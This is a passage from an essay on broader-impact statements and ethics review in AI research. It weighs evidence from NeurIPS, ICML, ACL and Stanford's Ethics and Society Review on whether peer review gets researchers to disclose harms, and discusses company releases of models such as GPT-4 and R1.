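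Requiring a statement does not ensure that researchers write about the harms of their work. At ISMIR, a music technology conference with an optional ethics page, Barnett and colleagues found that 37 of 133 papers in 2024 used the page and 29 discussed ethical implications. NIME, a conference on new musical instruments, requires a statement, and 49 of the 50 AI-related papers they examined had one. But NIME asks about matters such as funding, conflicts of interest and consent, and most authors wrote only a paragraph on those. Authors tend to answer what they are asked, so the wording of a requirement matters nearly as much as having one.

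### Where authors could find expertise

Hullman, who had worked on the study of 300 statements, wrote that many were "fairly vacuous", using words like "privacy" and "fairness" without really engaging with research on either. She also thought the requirement's supporters contradicted themselves by assuming both that harms are hard to see without careful reflection and that authors who have never considered them will describe them well. The post avoids this contradiction by calling many harms obvious, but a statement that repeats an obvious harm tells readers little.

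She proposed moving the discussion into the "related work" section, where authors already compare their paper with earlier research. They would cite scholars who have studied the harms of similar technology, and add their own thoughts only where they saw a gap. Researchers know how to do this, and they already expect reviewers to complain about missing citations. Nanayakkara, who read a draft, pointed out that the requirement is based on the assumption that authors are uniquely placed to comment on their work before anyone uses it. Hullman partly agreed, but thought this advantage did not make up for their lack of training and weak incentives.

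The proposal resembles the 2018 request by Hecht and colleagues that authors support claims about impact with prior research or reputable journalism. NeurIPS left out that requirement. A commenter on Hullman's post predicted that the proposal would produce boilerplate with citations, as authors rushing to meet a deadline copied the same few critical papers from one another. The commenter suggested letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit the statement and checking a year later whether those papers had worse effects. Hullman replied that she did not advocate the statements and doubted that they were useful, but expected them to stay.

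The commenter's objection is serious, since authors can copy a citation as easily as a sentence. But a reviewer can at least look up a citation and check whether it is relevant to the paper, which no one can do with ICML's stock text.

Other researchers have tried to give authors more help in thinking through the impacts of their work. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 researchers at technology companies, whose work can reach products quickly. Vaughan had been one of the chairs who created the NeurIPS checklist. The team found that misconceptions about societal impact were one obstacle. Researchers' relationships with product teams also mattered, as did company cultures that reward speed and a shortage of tools and support. This suggests that the Hacker News commenter was right about the missing tools, but that employers could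 supply some of them.

Deng and colleagues designed a template for assessing impacts with the 25 researchers and 16 people experienced in such assessments. Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company then tried it for a week, which revealed both strengths and limitations in the template. Interns may also have more time than senior researchers to fill in a new form, and less freedom to refuse it. *BLIP* (2024) presents a tool that helps computing researchers explore the undesirable consequences of technology, but describes it as a supporting measure that also requires changes in academic incentives.

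Language models may change the argument about expertise more than templates do. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) asked models for possible negative impacts of AI technologies, using descriptions taken from the news. The answers scored highly for coherence, relevance and plausibility, and models have improved a lot since. An engineer with no training in social science can now get a reasonable list of harms in seconds. But plausible harms are not necessarily likely, and an author can paste in a generated list with no more thought than a stock sentence. A reviewer would also find the list harder to recognise as boilerplate, because it would mention the paper's subject.

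Software can also help people read the statements. In *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024), Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues collected 1,580 statements of ethical concern from language processing papers and identified the concerns automatically with promising results. They also surveyed 200 people to compare researchers' concerns with those of the public and of professionals in the field. Organisers could use a method like this to find harms that a whole field neglects, but it would not establish whether one author's concern is well founded.

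Models also make it easier to apply the post's test, which is that authors should address any relevant harm that the media have covered widely. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) trained models on harms reported in the news, partly to include the concerns of groups that expert assessments usually leave out. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to summarise the negative impacts of AI in 32,439 news articles, which yielded 47,731 impacts. Many of these must overlap, but an author who consulted such a collection could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen any harm. It would be harder to choose the few impacts that the paper makes more likely, which requires the author's technical knowledge.

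## Whether peer review is the right place to ask

Peer reviewers may be the wrong people to ask researchers about the harms of their work, even if researchers can describe those harms well. Reviewers are anonymous, see a project only after it is finished, and never see much of what companies do. They also help decide whether a paper gets published, which gives authors a reason to be careful about what they tell reviewers.

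### Whether reviewers would judge politics

Conferences choose reviewers for their technical knowledge. If reviewers can also reject a paper over its effects on society, they can block research whose politics they dislike, and their anonymity makes it hard to hold them to account. This could happen with one of the post's own examples, robots replacing home care workers. People disagree about whether that is bad if care becomes cheaper, and a reviewer's answer may depend on their politics.

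Some readers objected to the NeurIPS rule from the start. A commenter on Ofer's *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "wokeness gone wild". *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, was more careful. It accepted that a conference could legitimately reject a paper on ethical grounds, such as misconduct or biased data, but warned of "a fine line" between that and rejecting papers because of their results or research questions.

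Hecht's group had replied that authors and reviewers need not agree on whether an effect is good or bad, as long as the paper lists it. Grant reviewers do have to weigh good against harm, and the group recommended that they read proposals generously until the field developed standards. They admitted that this would take time and that some early papers and proposals might bear "an unfair share of the transition costs". They thought this burden was small compared with the benefits, and fully expected some of their own papers to bear it. But it could also fall on doctoral students who need a publication and never signed the post.

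Hecht gave similar advice when NeurIPS adopted its rule. *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (Hullman, 2020) quotes him telling reviewers that they should evaluate submissions for "the rigor with which they disclose their impacts" and that judging the impacts themselves was not their job.

Peer review works well when a paper describes a harm and the reviewer only has to check the evidence. It works less well when a paper omits an effect, because the reviewer must first decide whether that effect is a harm worth mentioning. The post's media coverage test limits the reviewer's discretion, but relies on what editors chose to cover.

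*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) warns that disagreement can undermine ethical oversight when a field has not yet settled its norms. Its example is a 2015 paper at SIGCOMM, an ACM conference on computer networks. The researchers had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent. After a long debate, the committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. The dispute was about the researchers' methods rather than later uses of their results, but the outcome resembles the post's recommendation to publish the paper and state the problem openly.

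NeurIPS went further than the post by letting ethics specialists review the research itself. The program chairs' account of 2020, quoted by Hullman, and *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) report the results.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics reviewers | 22 | 105 |
| Papers eligible for ethics review | Flagged papers with strong technical reviews | All flagged papers |
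| Papers that received an ethics review | 13 | 250 |
| Conditionally accepted | 7 | 8, all later accepted |
| Rejected on ethical grounds | 4 | 1 |

These numbers are not evidence that reviewers were blocking research on a large scale. Even in 2020, the chairs rejected fewer than one submission in 2,000 on ethical grounds. They did not explain the four decisions, so outsiders could not tell which side of the "fine line" each fell on. In 2021 the chairs rejected the one paper because its authors could not realistically make the required changes before the final version was due. They also rejected a paper in the separate datasets track, partly over ethical concerns.

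The 2021 reviewers mostly asked authors to write more. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, read all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. About 67% recommended adding material and 6% removing some. The critics would worry about one of the latter, in which the reviewer wanted the authors to drop experiments on predicting whether people are attractive because this was not "a question devoid of politics". The reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, are not public and may have been harsher.

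Inconsistency was a bigger problem than censorship. In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions for ethics review, and in 97% of these cases only one reviewer did so. As an experiment, NeurIPS also sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. That is more overlap than chance would produce, but whether a paper faced an ethics review clearly depended a lot on who read it.

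The specialists disagreed too. In about a quarter of the papers that two of them reviewed, one saw an ethical issue and the other did not. Some ordinary reviewers had flagged papers simply because the results were poorly presented. Late in the process, the chairs searched by keyword and found papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices that nobody had flagged.

Better guidance, which both Bengio and colleagues and Prunkl and colleagues recommend, would probably help, but it may not be enough. Prunkl and colleagues point out that institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects, also vary widely in their decisions, despite decades of experience and a much narrower question to answer.

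All of this evidence concerns a process different from the one the post proposed. NeurIPS never tried the post's sanction of rejecting papers that hide their harms, and in 2020 the chairs did not reject any submission for lacking an impact statement. If they had enforced the rule as the post wanted, reviewers would have had a reason to reject hundreds of papers, and the worry about their power would have been much more serious.

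### Whether the rule rewards silence

Hullman noticed that the two parts of the 2020 process could together penalize authors for being candid. An author may know of a risk that reviewers are unlikely to think of, perhaps from having spent years on the topic. If the author describes the risk in the statement, a reviewer can flag the paper, ethics specialists then examine the research, and the conference may reject it. NeurIPS would still have kept its promise not to reject any paper solely because of its statement, since the official reason would be the research, even though the statement had led to the rejection.

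Hullman concluded that it seemed slightly safer for an author to keep quiet about a risk, because reviewers may never notice it, and if they do, the author is no worse off than if they had disclosed it. Her argument depends on reviewers being liable to miss the risk and on a thin statement doing the author little or no harm. Both conditions held at NeurIPS in 2020.

Authors who disclosed risks faced little danger, since only 13 papers reached the ethics reviewers. Leaving out risks could also backfire. Some of the seven papers that NeurIPS accepted conditionally in 2020 had to discuss their risks more clearly. Liu and colleagues found that in 2021 ethics reviewers criticised authors for omitting negative impacts, and one complained that a paper had "largely ignored" them. ICML similarly warns authors that its stock statement "will be apparent" if a reviewer later flags the paper. However,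 these penalties only affect authors whose papers somebody has flagged, and authors who stay silent are counting on nobody flagging theirs.

Fewer papers discussed societal impact once NeurIPS stopped requiring a statement. Liu's team found such a discussion in only 32.9% of the papers accepted in 2021, whereas about 90% had included at least an attempt the year before. In a random sample of 231 of these discussions, 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm and 2% put one into practice. The drop is consistent with Hullman's argument but doesn't prove it, because authors may also have wanted the space for other things or had nothing to say.

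The post's original design avoids part of the problem because reviewers penalise papers for hiding harms rather than for admitting them, so an author who expects reviewers to know about a harm does better by discussing it. This applies to the deepfakes and job losses that the post was meant to address, because the press had already written about them.

But the rule does little about the private knowledge that concerned Hullman. Reviewers cannot reject a paper for omitting a risk they have never heard of, and the media coverage test excuses authors from mentioning it. And if the field judged researchers on their choice of projects, as the post wanted, those who repeatedly listed serious harms in their papers would be supplying evidence against themselves.

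Grant applicants would have even more reason to keep quiet about harms, because under the post's rule they could lose the grant by admitting net harm. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment by Owen and Goldberg in which nanoscience researchers applying to a British funder had to submit a list of risks, covering environmental, health and societal impacts. Very few applicants addressed environmental impacts, none addressed future effects on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews they said that they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth", so fear of losing the money may not have been the main reason for the omissions. The applicants who dealt with larger impacts had brought in specialists from other fields.

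Company researchers face further pressure because, as Prunkl's group notes, their employers may want to play down some risks to protect sales or avoid legal liability. The group suggests prizes for good statements, encouragement to cite them, and work on reducing the legal and reputational risks of honesty. Prizes would reward authors who already want to write good statements, but are unlikely to persuade a company to publish something its lawyers dislike.

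A conference can also tell reviewers not to penalise candour. ACL did this in 2023, when it required every paper to include a limitations section. Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki (2023), in *ACL'23 Peer Review Policies*, asked reviewers "to not penalize the authors for seriously thinking through the limitations", including ethical ones. They argued that a field that rewards only positive accounts encourages hype and damages its own credibility. NeurIPS gave its reviewers a similar instruction in 2021. Such instructions should help keep candour from lowering a paper's score, but a reviewer who learns of a serious danger from a paper can hardly ignore it when deciding whether to flag the paper.

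In 2024, Hullman still listed the lack of incentives to be forthright as a main problem. Her proposal that authors cite existing criticism would help a little, because critics have less reason to hold back. It would not reveal a risk that only the author knows about.

### Whether submission is too late

When researchers submit a paper, they have usually finished the work. They can add a paragraph about its harms, but they have already chosen the question, built the system and spent the money.

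For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities about when they think about unintended consequences. All 20 worked on applied research and had built systems, and 18 described at least one project that had unintended consequences. All 20 called the subject important, but none considered it proactively as part of their research. They considered it when a grant application, a review board or a conference's ethics statement required it, or when something had already gone wrong.

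Their reasons were largely about speed. Several said that stopping to think about consequences conflicted with the pressure to publish. One said that a required statement leads researchers to think about society "when they are writing" rather than when they design their studies. Another called the statements a superficial fix that doesn't address the deeper question of whether a project should go ahead at all. Two had discovered harms after publication and found no practical way to add a warning to the paper.

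Some participants wrongly assumed that their review board would catch such problems. Under US rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the effects of research on society at large.

The sample is small, and Do and colleagues chose it deliberately, so it cannot show how common these habits are. People probably exaggerate their concern when an interviewer asks them about ethics, which makes it more striking that nobody claimed to plan ahead.

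Defenders of the 2018 post can answer that researchers submit papers repeatedly, so someone who expects to write about harms at the end of one project has a reason to think about them at the start of the next. The post predicted that researchers would change their designs in response. The interviews only partly support this argument, because requirements made people think about consequences, but mostly when they had to fill in the form. Three participants had dropped a project or an idea over its consequences, so researchers do sometimes change course when they learn of a problem early enough. One of them recalled an adviser who turned down an idea at the start of the doctorate because people could misuse it.

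Prunkl and colleagues compared the NeurIPS requirement with other checks on research. They call an impact "narrow" if it comes from the research process itself, such as harm to a volunteer, and "broad" if it includes the effects of later uses.

| | Research covered | Impacts | Positive or negative | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS requirement | All except very theoretical work | Broad | Both | Late |
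| Institutional review boards | Work with human subjects | Narrow | Both | Early |
| Some ACM conferences | Varies | Narrow | Both | Late |
| Funders | All | Broad | Mainly positive | Early |

None of these checks addresses broad harms early. The 2018 post would have filled this gap because it covered grant proposals as well as papers. NeurIPS could adopt only the part about papers, since it does not fund research. The objection about timing is therefore much stronger against NeurIPS than against the post.

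Stanford University has tried something close to the other part. In 2020, researchers there from several disciplines developed the Ethics and Society Review, which, as Deng and colleagues explain, applicants to a participating grant programme must complete before they receive funding. Applicants write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from different fields discusses the statement with them and may ask for changes.

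Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, who developed the review, tested it for a year with a large AI grant programme at Stanford. They reported in 2021 that all the researchers they surveyed were willing to go through it again, and that 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The respondents were also judging their own behaviour and depended on the programme for money.

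Even so, the Stanford findings are better evidence of changed research than anything from the conferences. Nishi's team found changes to methods or procedures in only 17% of the flagged papers they followed at ICLR. The comparison is rough because Nishi's team examined the papers, while the Stanford team relied on what researchers reported. But it makes sense that researchers would change a plan more readily than a finished study.

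The post relied on the threat of rejection, whereas the Stanford panel works with applicants to improve the project, which gives them less reason to hide a risk. The Stanford process takes more of everybody's time, and Do's group noted a warning that researchers without extra support could see such a process as a burden.

Asking early also has a drawback, because researchers know least about a system before they have built it. A participant in Do's study said it was "extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong" before seeing a system in use. An early review and a later statement could therefore reveal different harms. Prunkl's group also warn that a separate section can make ethics look like a box to tick. The UK's main research funder dropped its "Pathways to Impact" section in 2020 because it wanted applicants to consider impact throughout the proposal.

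### Whether reviewers see the research that matters

Peer review can only influence work that researchers submit. Deng and colleagues point out that much research on generative AI takes place in companies, which often turn results into products quickly. A company that wants to avoid a conference's questions can publish a report on its own website or not publish at all.

OpenAI submitted its paper on GPT-3 to NeurIPS in 2020, so it had to include an impact statement. In 2023 it described GPT-4 in a technical report that it released itself, along with a "system card" about the model's risks. The system card was far more detailed than most impact statements, which shows that a company can disclose harms without a reviewer asking. But OpenAI decided what to include, and no independent reviewer could require additions before publication.

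In September 2025, the editors of Nature wrote that none of the most widely used large language models had gone through independent peer review at a research journal. They were introducing a paper that was an exception, on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to add information about the model's training data and safety. However, the company had already released R1 in January, so a reviewer who asked about its harms could improve the paper but could no longer affect the decision to release the model. People had downloaded R1 millions of times before the reviewed paper appeared.

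Hecht and colleagues anticipated this problem in their 2018 post and wanted technology journalists to ask the questions that reviewers could not. They suggested that reporters ask, in every story about a computing innovation, whether it was likely to do more good or more harm. Reporters would then be making the overall judgement that Hecht and colleagues had tried not to ask of paper reviewers.

Unlike reviewers, journalists can investigate a company that submits no papers. They can also ask outside experts and publish the answers whether or not the company cooperates. But they cannot delay a release or demand a revision, and they usually learn about a product when the company announces it. They also have little reason to write about the thousands of technical papers that never make news, where peer review has its broadest coverage.

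In two cases from Do's interviews, criticism from outside peer review had an effect. One researcher put a paper online with a demonstration of a language system, expecting few people to try it. The public fed it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights fixing it and answering critics on Twitter before issuing a disclaimer. Another researcher read comments on Reddit about a video of her project, realised she had missed something and changed her research topic. In both cases, the public could respond only because the researchers had already released their work.
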